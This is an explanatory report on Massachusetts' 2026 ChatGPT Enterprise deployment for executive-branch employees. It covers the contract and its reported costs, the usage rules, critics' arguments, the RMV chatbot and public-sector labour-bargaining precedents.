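# The Massachusetts ChatGPT assistant for 40,000 state employees

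## What Massachusetts bought and how the rollout works

The Massachusetts AI assistant is a workspace of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that the state government provides to its employees for office work such as drafting, summarising and note-taking. Governor Maura Healey announced it on 13 February 2026. It is meant for all the agencies under the governor (the executive branch), which together employ nearly 40,000 people. These include the Registry of Motor Vehicles (RMV) and MassHealth, the state's Medicaid programme. The assistant does not cover the legislature or the courts. The Executive Office of Technology Services and Security (EOTSS), the state's central technology office, runs the rollout under Secretary Jason Snyder.

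Officials said the assistant would speed up routine tasks and would not replace workers. Unions, some legislators and privacy advocates objected to the timing, the vendor and the handling of residents' data. The Pioneer Institute, a Boston think tank, welcomed the purchase and asked for much more. Much of the argument depends on details of the deal, but press accounts differ on the price, the contract length and the number of users.

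### From the FutureTech Act to the launch

In January 2024 Healey filed the FutureTech Act, a bill to modernise the state's information technology, and she signed it that July. The act authorised $25 million for AI projects in state government, according to EOTSS's *Artificial Intelligence at the Commonwealth*. That was about 2 per cent of a package that StateScoop put at $1.23 billion over five years, most of it for cybersecurity, websites and back-office systems. The authorisation lets the state borrow for these projects but does not commit it to any particular purchase. It is unclear whether the assistant's licence fees come out of the $25 million.

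EOTSS issued guidelines for generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content) in April 2024 and turned them into a policy at the end of January 2025. It also set up a "sandbox", a closed environment where agencies could try out AI tools before using them regularly. University students built some of the early tools. Most did one job each. For example, an RMV chatbot answers licensing questions from the public, and another helps highway engineers navigate technical specifications.

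The assistant was a different sort of purchase, a general tool for employees in any job. In October 2025 the state published a request for quotes (RFQ), a document in which a government invites eligible suppliers to bid on a described purchase. BINJ's *Massachusetts Government To Procure A Chat-Based AI Assistant* reported that the state wanted a chat-based assistant for "the daily work of more than 40,000 Executive Branch employees" that could draft, summarise, analyse and translate. Alex Mark, a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, told BINJ that the state seemed interested in developing its own assistant rather than buying one. The state ultimately bought a commercial product, with consultants to help adapt it.

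The state judged proposals on security and privacy compliance, usability and accessibility, training plans, flexible licensing, and commitment to a long partnership and responsible AI, according to Government Technology's *Massachusetts Is Deploying an AI Assistant for Its Workforce*. On 27 January 2026, EOTSS named Carahsoft, a government technology reseller offering OpenAI's product, the apparent successful bidder. The date comes from bidding documents described in Young's (2026) *Massachusetts Launching ChatGPT Assistant Across Executive Branch*, written for the State House News Service.

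Healey first announced the news to a technology-industry audience on the evening of 12 February. She spoke at the launch of the Massachusetts AI Coalition, a business group, at the Boston headquarters of the wearable-device maker WHOOP. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined by video. Healey said that rapid improvement was now achievable, according to Hoodline's *Healey’s ChatGPT Gamble Hands 40,000 State Workers An AI Sidekick* (2026). Young noted that the event did not appear on her public schedule. The official announcement followed the next morning, and EOTSS staff became the first users.

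### What ChatGPT Enterprise is

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer prompts with new text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers to make it follow instructions. When an employee types a request, the model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

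The same procedure also causes the model's typical errors, because it selects text that fits the context, and a false sentence can fit as well as a true one. If the training material on a subject was thin, contradictory or out of date, as it might be for a rarely used state regulation or a form that an agency changed last month, the model can still produce a fluent answer that cites a plausible but nonexistent section number. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. Supplying the right document, or letting the program search for it, makes them rarer but does not eliminate them. A summary can still omit an exception that matters to a claimant.

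ChatGPT Enterprise is OpenAI's paid version of ChatGPT for organisations. It puts models of this kind inside a workspace where the customer's administrators assign licences and decide which features employees may use. OpenAI promises that, by default, it will not train its models on customers' inputs. Massachusetts calls its copy a walled-off workspace, meaning that what employees type does not train public models.

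OpenAI has expanded the product since the February launch. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August 2026 OpenAI had made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. This federal authorisation does not show which models or settings Massachusetts employees have.

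### What the contract covers

The fullest public account of the contract is the Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (Blank, 2026). It reports that the state bought up to 30,000 licences of ChatGPT Enterprise and might have to buy additional "advanced units" for some uses. The contract also contains terms on data protection, the use and deletion of agency data, and intellectual property.

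The state promised access to its whole workforce of 40,000, the number in the headlines, but under the terms Blank describes, only 30,000 people could hold a licence at once. That is enough if at least a quarter of employees never take up the offer, which is plausible for a voluntary tool.

The contract includes two features beyond basic chat, connectors and custom agents. A connector lets the assistant read an agency's own files or databases. Typically, the software searches the linked material for passages relevant to the employee's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. A benefits worker could then ask about the agency's current manual instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Custom agents are versions of the assistant that an agency configures for a particular workflow or department, so that staff do not have to explain the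 job each time. These features make the assistant more useful for casework, but they also make it more likely to handle residents' records.

The contract also includes Codex, OpenAI's tool for turning instructions in ordinary language into computer code. Two consulting firms, Boston Consulting Group and Slalom, are to help EOTSS revise how it reviews and monitors agencies' ideas for AI, run working groups and hackathons to develop use cases (defined jobs for which an agency uses AI), assemble libraries of ready-made prompts, and train employees. OpenAI had already named both firms as partners when it offered ChatGPT Enterprise to the federal workforce in 2025.

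The state said in the RFQ that it was "seeking more than the procurement of a software tool", and the consultancy work supports this. But a licence alone does little to change how an agency works. Blank says that using the technology is up to each agency and worker, so the contract makes connectors and agents available but is not evidence that any given office has switched them on.

### The price and the term

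Published reports give three figures for the cost. Young reported that OpenAI's best and final offer, submitted by Carahsoft, was between $1.56 million and $3.36 million, depending on how many employees used the tool. Hoodline, citing The Boston Globe, reported a monthly fee that starts at $13 per user and falls toward $9 as more workers join. CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, later described a contract worth roughly $4.3 million a year.

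Multiplying the number of users by the monthly price and by twelve shows how far these figures agree.

| Users | Price per user per month | Cost per year | Published figure it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $13 | $1.56 million | Lower end of the bid |
| 40,000 | $9 | $4.32 million | The reported $4.3 million |
| 30,000 | $12 | $4.32 million | The reported $4.3 million |
| 40,000 | $7 | $3.36 million | Upper end of the bid |
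| 28,000 | $10 | $3.36 million | Upper end of the bid |

The first row matches exactly, which lends some support to the $13 price and suggests that the bid figures are annual. The only other source for the $13 price is a second-hand report in an article that Hoodline marks as AI-assisted. The second row fits equally well, and the simplest explanation of the $4.3 million is that it covers the whole executive branch at the lowest price. But 30,000 licences at $12 come to the same sum, and $12 is within the reported range.

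The bid's upper figure, $3.36 million, is harder to explain. For 40,000 users, $9 per user per month would come to $4.32 million a year, and $13 would come to $6.24 million. Reaching $3.36 million would take either a price of $7, which no published account mentions, or fewer users, such as 28,000 at $10. The bid's highest band may have covered less than the full workforce, or the price may have changed between the bid and the signed contract. The $4.3 million might also include consulting services that the bid figure left out. The contract's price schedule would settle the matter, but until it is published, $4.3 million a year is best read as the approximate cost at full use.

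The RFQ called for an initial term of two years, with extensions if both sides agreed, but Hoodline and CommonWealth Beacon both describe a three-year contract. The state probably signed for three years, since an RFQ sets out what a government asks for before any negotiation. Three years at $4.3 million a year would come to about $13 million, though a gradual rollout with a per-user fee should cost less in its early months.

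Massachusetts's reported starting price per user is roughly half of Pennsylvania's, for a far larger order. Pennsylvania pays $25 a month for each of 721 employees with ChatGPT Enterprise, or about $216,000 a year, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with California that waives the monthly per-user fee for ChatGPT Enterprise and halves the usage charge for eligible public agencies, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. A bill based on usage is hard to compare with a flat fee because it is lower when employees seldom open the program.

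### The rules for employees

The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* set out the everyday rules. Employees may choose whether and how much to use the assistant. Those who use ChatGPT for work must use the licence the state assigns them and may not open a separate account with a state email address. They may use the assistant only for state business, such as drafting documents, summarising reports or researching a work topic. They may not generate sensitive content "without proper review".

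The state bans the public versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on state-issued devices and forbids employees to give those services non-public state data, Young reported. Employees who have ChatGPT on a personal phone are not allowed to use it for work. These rules are easier to follow when employees have an approved alternative, which is part of the case for the purchase.

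The state tells employees that the assistant exists to support their work and "not to actively monitor it". It logs basic system activity for security, audit and compliance, and reviews the logs only when needed, through legal and administrative processes. Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that managers have no access to their employees' queries and prompts. That does not make prompts secret, since under the state's AI policy, text that employees generate with such tools may fall under the public records law. The assistant's memory feature may also keep certain facts from earlier sessions, such as a user's preferences or role.

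Under the central rule, which Snyder calls "human at the helm," employees direct the tool, check its output and answer for the result, including any mistakes ChatGPT makes. CBS News' *Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees* quotes him telling WBZ, the CBS station in Boston, "You are still guiding it, and you have to take ownership of it." He said in the interview with CommonWealth Beacon that a person will review anything the assistant helps to produce before it reaches the public.

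EOTSS's *Enterprise Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) requires agencies to maintain continuous fact-checking and human verification, which should include more than one level of internal review and approval. Agencies must label AI-generated content conspicuously and explain how someone reviewed and edited it. One of the policy's sample labels has a blank for the reviewer's name. Before putting personally identifiable information into a generative AI system, employees must consult their agency's legal and security teams, and they should use only the minimum that the task needs. Officials list note-taking among the assistant's uses, but employees may not use AI tools to record or transcribe meetings unless agency counsel or the agency's recording policy allows it.

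The employee FAQ is much less demanding than the full policy. It asks users to review what they put in and what comes out, but does not mention labels or a second reviewer. If staff follow only the FAQ, "human at the helm" will in practice mean one person rereading a draft. But applying the full policy to every routine email would use up much of the time the assistant is supposed to save.

### The promise to residents

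In its FAQ for residents, the state promises that they will still deal with humans when they call, email or visit an agency, and that AI "is not being used to make decisions about eligibility or services". Government Technology reported the same limit on the assistant. A MassHealth worker might therefore use it to draft a letter explaining a decision, but may not use it to make the decision.

The promise covers who makes decisions, so it still allows AI to prepare material for the deciding official. The state already uses a tool for this, separate from the ChatGPT workspace. In December 2025 the Department of Transitional Assistance, which administers federal food benefits in Massachusetts, began piloting a program from the consultancy Accenture that transcribes eligibility calls and summarizes them with a language model. Callers hear about the tool in advance and can opt out. A caseworker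 can edit each summary before it goes into the caller's benefits record, according to The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026). A human still determines the benefit, using that record.

### Was Massachusetts first?

Healey's office announced that Massachusetts would be the first state to adopt ChatGPT for its entire executive branch. In the press release, which iBerkshires reproduced almost in full as *Mass. First State to Deploy ChatGPT Across Executive Branch*, the office acknowledged that other states had run "limited pilot programs for ChatGPT" but called the Massachusetts rollout "the first enterprise-wide deployment of the tool". Pennsylvania had earlier run such a pilot with 175 employees.

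Blank calls the governor's claim overstated. Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah had already built or bought similar applications for their employees. The closest parallel is ChatVT, which Vermont's government started in 2025. It uses OpenAI's technology, and the state's chief data and AI officer described it as looking like ChatGPT with some Vermont logos on it.

Both sides can be right. The four earlier states undercut any claim that Massachusetts was the first to give its workforce a general AI assistant, but the press release made a narrower claim about providing ChatGPT itself, as OpenAI sells it, to a whole executive branch. None of the four examples contradicts that. ChatVT runs on OpenAI's technology but is Vermont's own application, and Blank does not identify ChatGPT Enterprise as the product in the other three.

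Even the narrow claim was a forecast when Healey made it. On 13 February only the staff of one office were using the assistant. Massachusetts could be called the first state to commit to a full deployment, but it had not completed one.

### The rollout by late 2026

The state planned to start with EOTSS and add other agencies over the following months. On its undated rollout page, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant*, it explains that a small pilot would test ChatGPT in real work settings and help refine training and support before access widened. It promises access for all executive-branch employees "over the next several months", but the page doesn't include a count of users or agencies.

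Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that agencies with regulated data would get closed workspaces suited to their needs, and that one for health data, built to comply with the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, was still in development. Until it was ready, a MassHealth employee with an ordinary licence could draft a memo but would have had no approved place to work on members' medical information.

The assistant was in use by autumn 2026. On 20 October, after a series of AI hacking incidents elsewhere, Smith (2026) went back to state officials to ask how they were protecting the resident data that passes through the assistant (*State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*). No figure has come to light for how many employees or agencies had access by late 2026. The state pays per user, so how much it has spent on the assistant is also unknown.

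## The supporters' case, and the view that the plan does too little

The Healey administration makes modest claims about what the assistant does in any one job. Snyder told CBS News that it does "like a slice of the job" and may make writing notes much easier, but "doesn't replace the entirety of the job". The state promises on its *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* page to "give minutes back on your mission", and tells staff in the *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* that they can use the time for "higher-value work". Residents "may notice" faster responses and clearer communication, according to the state's FAQ for the public, which Young quoted.

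This argument is that the tool shortens routine tasks and employees then spend the time saved on work that matters more to residents. The second part is vaguer because the FAQ does not define higher-value work. For a MassHealth caseworker, it might mean phoning an applicant about a missing document or writing longer memos.

Thomas Myers, general counsel and chief privacy officer at EOTSS, told a panel on AI in state government that the state is not replacing workers and that its aims are "better outcomes" and "better service delivery", the politics newsletter MASSterList reported. His example was a tool that lets highway engineers search their codes and regulations. The state built that tool for one group of employees before it bought ChatGPT, so it is better evidence for specialised tools than for a general assistant.

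### Training, staffing and a long-term partner

Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that AI is "not going away" and that the state's first concern is to train everybody to use it. That reason does not depend on how much time the assistant saves. His broader claim that technologies never arrive and then disappear is too strong, since the telex and the pager did, but his argument depends only on AI remaining part of office work. If it does, employees who practise now under the state's rules should be better prepared than those who pick it up on their own.

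Many public employees do lack that practice. InnovateUS, which trains government staff, has taught more than 250,000 of them, and nearly two-thirds of participants said they had never used generative AI at work, according to *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use* (McCue, 2026). Massachusetts had begun to address this before it chose OpenAI. EOTSS's *Commonwealth AI Center of Excellence* (2025) described AI training for all 40,000-plus state employees and a pilot of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

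There is also a fiscal argument. According to CommonWealth Beacon's summary of the administration's thinking, demand for state services keeps climbing while agencies are overstretched, and AI could help close the gap without adding staff. The low price supports this argument, since $4.3 million a year for 40,000 people is about $108 per employee. If an hour of staff time costs the state $50 (an assumed round figure), each employee would have to save a little over two hours a year to cover the fee, leaving aside time spent on training. But the state gains financially only if employees use the saved hours for work it would otherwise have paid someone else to do.

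The administration also wanted help changing how agencies work. In the RFQ, it asked for "a partner who will work alongside us" and said technology alone would not bring success. It required bidders to explain how they would help agencies find valuable uses and how they would help evaluate "resident, workforce, and economic outcomes".

OpenAI's *AI Assistant & Implementation Partner* (2025), its written answers to the state's questions about its bid, outlines what such a partnership might include. For an order of 30,000 licences or more, OpenAI offered a dedicated expert for a year, training tailored to employees' roles, several hackathons and a network of employee "champions" who would encourage colleagues. It also offered three to six flagship projects for agency executives, which it called "light-house" use cases. A smaller order would bring two or three such projects and a shared expert.

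According to the same document, OpenAI's bid ranged from $13 per user per month for 10,000 licences down to $7 for 40,000. The 40,000 licences would come to exactly $3.36 million a year, the upper figure. The $4.3 million reported later must therefore include something beyond the licences in that bid, or reflect a change in the terms.

OpenAI offered a customised "value survey" to measure results. A survey can show whether employees feel they work faster but not whether a benefits letter went out sooner, so the state would have to use its own service records to measure the resident outcomes in the RFQ.

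### The Pioneer Institute's criticism

Gary Blank, the Pioneer Institute fellow who wrote its April 2026 brief, has worked in state government, management consulting and the White House. He says the administration "should be commended" for launching the assistant. But he argues that employees will mostly use a general chatbot to research and draft emails, reports and presentations, which speeds up existing routines without changing them. He fears this efficiency "may take the place of transforming the work itself".

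His clearest example is the call centre, where Massachusetts has given staff AI tools to search the rules on MassHealth and unemployment benefits. Blank would prefer that the state use AI to improve the programmes so that fewer people had to call. Suppose that thousands of people phone every month because a renewal letter does not explain which pay stubs to send. An AI search tool might cut each call from six minutes to four. A clearer letter, or a web page that checks the documents before an applicant submits them, would make most of the calls unnecessary.

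Blank treats use by people outside government as a rough sign of this deeper change. He counted 20 AI use cases that Healey or Snyder had announced in the two years before the ChatGPT launch, and only three were for outside users. One is the RMV's virtual assistant. Another, GrantWell, helps cities and towns find federal grants and write the applications, and the third helps farms, businesses and others search for state environmental grants. The other 17 serve state employees and include a contract-review tool for agency lawyers and a program that turns education complaints into reports.

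Blank concedes that the sign is imperfect, because an internal tool can also transform a programme. A system that cut the time to process a benefits application from weeks to days would matter a great deal to applicants, even if they never saw it.

He also compares the 20 use cases in Massachusetts with 120 in Virginia. Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts Has Taken an Important Step on Government AI*, the press release for the brief, used this comparison to place Massachusetts "far behind" the leaders. But the two totals measure different things, because Virginia's covers applications that its agencies are using or planning, while Blank built the Massachusetts total from public announcements. Seven of his 20 entries carry the name of a prize, such as the "Game Changer Award", and for several of those he gives little beyond the tool's name. The Massachusetts list may therefore include some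 prototypes and miss working tools that nobody announced.

Federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI systems, but Massachusetts does not publish one. Blank asks for one, and the state may already have much of the material. Its guidelines require every agency to create an inventory of its generative AI, according to Digital Government Hub's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts Acceptable Use and Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

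Even a complete inventory would leave open the more important question of whether the tools help the public. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, from the Beeck Center, a policy group at Georgetown University, reports that the federal inventory grew from 1,757 use cases to 3,611 in a year, and that about half of recent entries concern support functions such as finance and human resources. The center would rather count results for the public. It cites Wisconsin, which used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licences and where the number of licences rose by 35 per cent over any earlier two-year period. More applicants may account for some of that rise, but the figure does measure an outcome for residents.

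Pioneer's proposals are less consistent than its criticism. Blank advises agencies to begin with operations and services and to avoid surveillance, predictions and automated decisions. But in the press release, he and Pioneer's executive director, Jim Stergios, hope that AI will stop improper payments. Agencies often look for improper payments by predicting which claims are suspect, so that goal is hard to reconcile with Blank's advice. The Beeck Center warns that a system that catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people has failed.

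### The Registry's virtual assistant

The RMV chatbot, the best example in Blank's brief, began with a specific problem. From 7 May 2025, federal rules required travellers to show a REAL ID licence or another accepted document, such as a passport, to board a domestic flight. As the deadline approached, calls and web traffic surged as people asked which papers would prove their identity or residence. The Registry already had a chatbot, but it had only a few dozen prewritten answers for about half a million questions a year.

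A joint team from the RMV and the state's digital service replaced it in 83 days, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Launching the Commonwealth's first generative AI Virtual Assistant*. The new chatbot composes its answers from the Registry's information, and at launch it worked in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Because the chatbot would repeat any error in that information, the team also corrected and updated the web pages. In its first month the chatbot handled 1,500 conversations a day. Negative feedback on the Registry's pages fell by 60 per cent, and 40 per cent fewer people left the site without finishing their task.

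Blank adds that calls to the agency dropped by 1,000 a day and emails by 200 a week. He attributes these figures to EOTSS and to NeuroSoph, the technology vendor, both of which have an interest in the project's success. He doesn't give the starting number of calls or the dates compared. The dates matter because calls would have fallen after the REAL ID rush even if the Registry had changed nothing, so a comparison that began at the peak would overstate the chatbot's effect.

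The better web pages also helped people who arrived through a search engine and never opened the chatbot, which makes the chatbot's own effect even harder to judge. Usage figures are a poor measure of its quality, too. If the half a million questions a year went to the old chatbot, it handled almost 1,400 a day, and the new one was not much busier in its first month. Published totals range from more than 200,000 inquiries in CommonWealth Beacon to more than 300,000 customers in Route Fifty's *Public-facing AI tools could yield more efficiency gains for states, report says* (2026). The gap may reflect different dates, or a confusion between people and questions.

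A large effect is still plausible. Nebraska's motor vehicle department piloted a similar assistant that answered 88,000 questions from 38,000 people, and its deputy director said calls fell by 20 per cent in some areas, according to StateScoop. This evidence has the same weakness, because it comes from the agency and its vendor.

If the Massachusetts figure is right, the benefit is considerable. At an assumed five minutes each, 1,000 calls a day take about 83 hours of staff time, the work of roughly ten people. A general assistant could save more in total, since one minute a day for each of 40,000 employees comes to 667 hours. But a manager can reassign ten people's worth of time at one call centre to harder cases, and can do little with single minutes spread across thousands of employees.

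The chatbot supports Blank's case for public tools better than his case for transformation. Residents can find out what to bring without waiting on the phone, but they still need the same papers and must follow the same steps to get a licence. Public tools may also create work. A New America report predicted that AI will increase demand for government services by making it easier for residents to send requests (New America, *AI Risks Creating a 'Demand Machine' for Governments, Report Warns*, 2026). Information about REAL ID probably carries little of that risk. A chatbot that helped people file complaints or benefit claims would carry more, although extra claims from eligible people would be a success for the programme as well as a cost.

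The state has since moved in the direction Blank wanted. The chatbot now also answers questions about unemployment assistance, taxes, child support and highway tolls, according to EOTSS's *Mass.gov Virtual Assistant Inquiry/Support*. The chatbot would still count as one use case under Blank's method.

### Starting from the problem

Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on governments' use of AI, sets a stricter test than Blank does. He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* that governments should first find the points of friction in their operations and only then ask whether AI can help. He thinks AI "should be the best solution" available, rather than just one that helps. He judges the technology by the value it creates, not by how many employees use it.

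His test requires a comparison with cheaper remedies. At the Registry, the obvious alternative to a chatbot was the better web pages that the team wrote during the project. Those pages alone might have prevented most of the calls. The state introduced both in one project, so its published results cannot separate their effects.

The highway engineers' search tool that Myers praised also began with a problem. Experienced engineers were retiring, and new ones had to learn to navigate many manuals and specifications. Sai Panindra Santosh Kumar Majji, a Northeastern University student on placement at the state transportation department in 2024, built a prototype that used a few of these documents to answer questions. He revised it using engineers' feedback, and the department put the finished tool, called HEKA, into use that November. Majji said engineers worked 78 per cent faster with it than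 with manual research, according to Northeastern University's *AI assistant built by Northeastern grad helps MassDOT engineers work faster* (2025).

The 78 per cent gain applies only to time spent looking things up. *HEKA*, a project page from the Burnes Center for Social Change, the Northeastern centre behind the student programme, attributes the figure to early testing against manual search and does not give the number of engineers or tasks. An engineer who spends a tenth of the week looking things up would save about 8 per cent of the week. That would still be a good result for a student project if the answers were correct.

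HEKA also supports the other side of the argument, because Majji made his prototype with ChatGPT. He sat among the engineers and knew their problem, and he used a general tool to build a specialised one.

### Letting employees find the uses

The administration could make a similar reply to both critics. In its employee FAQ, the state encourages staff to "identify and share use cases", which it says will help the tool "meet real needs". Employees know their own tedious tasks well, while no central office can know every such task in an organisation of 40,000 people. A licence costs little, and the contract lets an agency turn a good idea into a custom agent for a whole team.

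A story from the state's transit agency, the MBTA, fits this view. Eric Paley, a venture capitalist who works in the state's economic development office, says the MBTA's chief, Phil Eng, used AI to identify expensive vehicle parts that the agency was stockpiling but never using, and that the agency has saved tens of millions of dollars. MASSterList reported Paley's account, which is second-hand and doesn't name the AI tool. Still, it shows how someone who knows an operation might find a use that a technology office would miss.

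Eng, though, could change what the agency bought. A clerk with the same licence can draft explanations of a confusing form faster but usually has no authority to abolish it. Blank therefore wants agency heads to explore AI themselves instead of leaving it to their technology officers. The critics have the better argument here, because broad access gives far more employees the ability to notice problems than the power to fix them.

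Inexperience is another obstacle. McCue reports that trainees less familiar with AI knew of few uses beyond writing reports and summarising files. Without guidance, such employees would probably use a chatbot for the routine drafting that Blank predicts. The finding strengthens Snyder's case for training, but Blank doubts that general ChatGPT lessons will help employees much, because what they need to learn depends on the use. The role-based training in OpenAI's bid would answer that objection if it covered the work employees actually do, such as reviewing permits.

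Massachusetts is trying both approaches, but in an unusual order. States often began with general-purpose tools and broad experiments and later turned to particular problems, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Massachusetts first announced a series of specialised tools and then bought the general-purpose ChatGPT assistant.

Pennsylvania ran its earlier ChatGPT pilot across 14 agencies, partly to learn where the tool was useful, then published the results and expanded. An official told Nihill (2026), in *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout*, that early work focused on the lowest-risk uses. One later project flags blurry documents before people submit them with food-benefit applications, so applicants can send a legible copy. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said it helps to learn about a tool's inaccuracies before every employee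 has it. Massachusetts also planned a small pilot, but it had already announced access for the whole executive branch.

### Evidence that would favour either approach

Broad access would look like the better approach if employees found many uses that no central team had proposed, and if other offices adopted them. The state could publish a list of these uses and how many people still relied on each one six months later. Some should also show up in service records, for instance as fewer days to issue a permit. Blank's prediction would have held up if, a year from now, most prompts were requests to polish emails and waiting times had not changed.

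Because the rollout is phased, EOTSS could test whether the assistant reduces backlogs and error rates. It could choose similar offices within one agency, give half of them access first by lottery, and compare the two groups over the following months. Comparing whole agencies would be less reliable, because those that handle medical records must wait for a special workspace and differ from the rest in many other ways.

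Specialised tools need the same scrutiny. The RMV chatbot has spread to other agencies' websites. If the agencies added it at different times, EOTSS could compare call volumes before and after each agency's start date with volumes at agencies that did not yet have it. If calls fell at each agency after it added the chatbot, with no REAL ID deadline to explain the drop, that would be much stronger evidence than the figure of 1,000 calls a day. To meet Fagan's test as well, a few agencies would have to rewrite their web pages first and add the chatbot later.

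## The unions' case for bargaining before the rollout

The National Association of Government Employees (NAGE), which represents about 15,000 Massachusetts state employees, objected to the assistant the day Healey announced it. The union wanted to negotiate the terms of its use before the state rolled it out across the executive branch. Theresa McGoldrick, NAGE's national executive vice president, gave Young the union's account.

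### The pilot NAGE agreed to

Officials met NAGE in the week of the launch and gave what McGoldrick called a "very high-level, nonspecific overview" of the tool. The union demanded to bargain and agreed that the state could run a voluntary pilot with EOTSS employees before an eventual rollout to other agencies. On Friday 13 February, employees across the executive branch received an email announcing the assistant. McGoldrick said the announcement was "very different than what we thought we were agreeing to."

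The two plans were closer than that remark suggests. The state did start with EOTSS, and by Young's account the union knew a wider rollout would eventually follow. But a pilot normally comes before a decision, so that its results, or bargaining, can still change the plan. Healey committed the state to a rollout across the whole executive branch before the first users could report anything. The state was also inconsistent in its wording, since a question in the *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* still refers to "this pilot".

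McGoldrick complained that the administration was promising to negotiate while already introducing the assistant, which she thought was the wrong way round.

The administration had expected some resistance. While officials were planning the announcement, one wrote in an email that Healey's labour adviser, Roger Brunelle, should be kept informed because the unions would likely need "that extra touch". MASSterList reported the email, which came out through a public records request. The email concerned outreach and does not show whether anyone considered bargaining earlier. Jonathan Cohn, policy director of the advocacy group Progressive Massachusetts, told The Shoestring that Healey had not asked state employees whether the tools would help them before she committed to the contract.

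### What NAGE fears

NAGE does not oppose AI outright. McGoldrick said it can be "an excellent research tool" and that helping someone do a job is very different from taking the job away. She wanted to work with the administration on protections. But early feedback at a NAGE board meeting on the day of the announcement was that state employees were not eager to use the assistant.

Some at the meeting feared that AI would take over "significant job duties", although McGoldrick did not think the state intended this. Even without layoffs, a clerk who spends half the week drafting letters could lose most of that work and be left with duties that the state considers worth a lower grade.

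The unions also feared that voluntary use would become compulsory in practice. Use is officially optional, but if employees who use the assistant clear twelve cases a day and their colleagues clear ten, a manager may come to treat twelve as normal.

McGoldrick raised the risk that employees would be blamed for a data breach. An employee might paste a resident's details into the assistant without realising that the rules forbid it. Under the state's rules, employees are responsible for the result, so whoever typed the prompt would be the obvious person to discipline.

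### What the state must bargain over

McGoldrick also said, "Bargaining is supposed to come first, that's what the law says." The law is chapter 150E of the Massachusetts General Laws, which governs bargaining by public employees. *Section 6* requires employers and unions to negotiate in good faith over wages, hours, standards of productivity and performance, and other terms and conditions of employment. Neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession.

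A public employer breaks the law if it changes one of these conditions, or introduces a new one, without first giving the union notice and a chance to bargain. The two sides must keep bargaining until they agree or reach an impasse, when further talks would be useless. Bargaining gives a union time and some influence, but not a veto. After an impasse, the employer may generally impose its last position, as the law firm Murphy, Hesse, Toomey & Lehane (2010) explained in training slides for employers.

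Management may make some decisions alone, such as what services an agency will provide, but must still bargain over their effects on workers. Lawyers call this impact bargaining. The Commonwealth Employment Relations Board, which hears appeals within the state's Department of Labor Relations, applied this distinction in a *Decision on Appeal* about the Board of Higher Education. The Board of Higher Education had moved work out of a union's bargaining unit, the group of jobs the union represents. The labour board found that the Board of Higher Education should have bargained over the impacts of that decision, and narrowed the remedy accordingly.

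Impact bargaining can cover quite detailed rules. *Newton v. Commonwealth Employment Relations Board* (2021) concerned fitness-for-duty medical examinations of employees. The labour board had concluded that the city should have bargained over the criteria and procedure for them. By the same reasoning, even if the administration was free to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, NAGE could ask to bargain over training for the tool, the use of its logs and discipline for mistakes made with it.

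### When a tool changes working conditions

NAGE lost a case that shows when an employer can introduce a new method of supervision without bargaining. A newly hired head clerk at the state's fisheries and wildlife department kept making typing errors. Her supervisor gave her a worksheet to record when she started and finished each document, and the people who wrote the documents noted why any needed retyping. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts/Commissioner of Administration and Finance and NAGE* (1987), the Massachusetts Labor Relations Commission dismissed the union's complaint because the supervisor was already judging the quality, quantity and timeliness of the clerk's work. The state would have had to bargain if the worksheet had changed those standards. The commission contrasted this with an earlier case in which a town had replaced six evaluation criteria with sixty-two.

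The Commonwealth Employment Relations Board, the state's labour board, reached the opposite result in a case about tracking devices. In 2012 the city of Springfield installed GPS in its public works trucks and soon told a foreman, who was also the union's president, that he had made two unauthorised trips on union business. The board ruled in June 2015 that the city had a duty to bargain over the devices, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts State Labor Board Finds Duty to Bargain Over Installation of GPS*. Its decision kept the exception from the typist's case, which lets an employer change how it enforces existing rules if the underlying conditions of employment stay the same.

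The closest precedent for the assistant comes from MassHealth. In early 2019, managers there noticed many very short calls and began secretly listening to benefits workers through a phone system feature they had never used before. The state disciplined eleven employees. Their union, Local 509 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), filed a charge. The state replied that its technology policies already allowed monitoring and that listening in was only a more reliable way to enforce old rules.

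The labour board rejected both arguments. It ordered MassHealth to stop listening until it had bargained and to rescind the discipline, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the decision in *Commonwealth v. Commonwealth Employment Relations Board* (2022). Listening gave managers a new kind of information and made discipline more likely. The phone feature already existed, but the violation began when managers started using it on employees.

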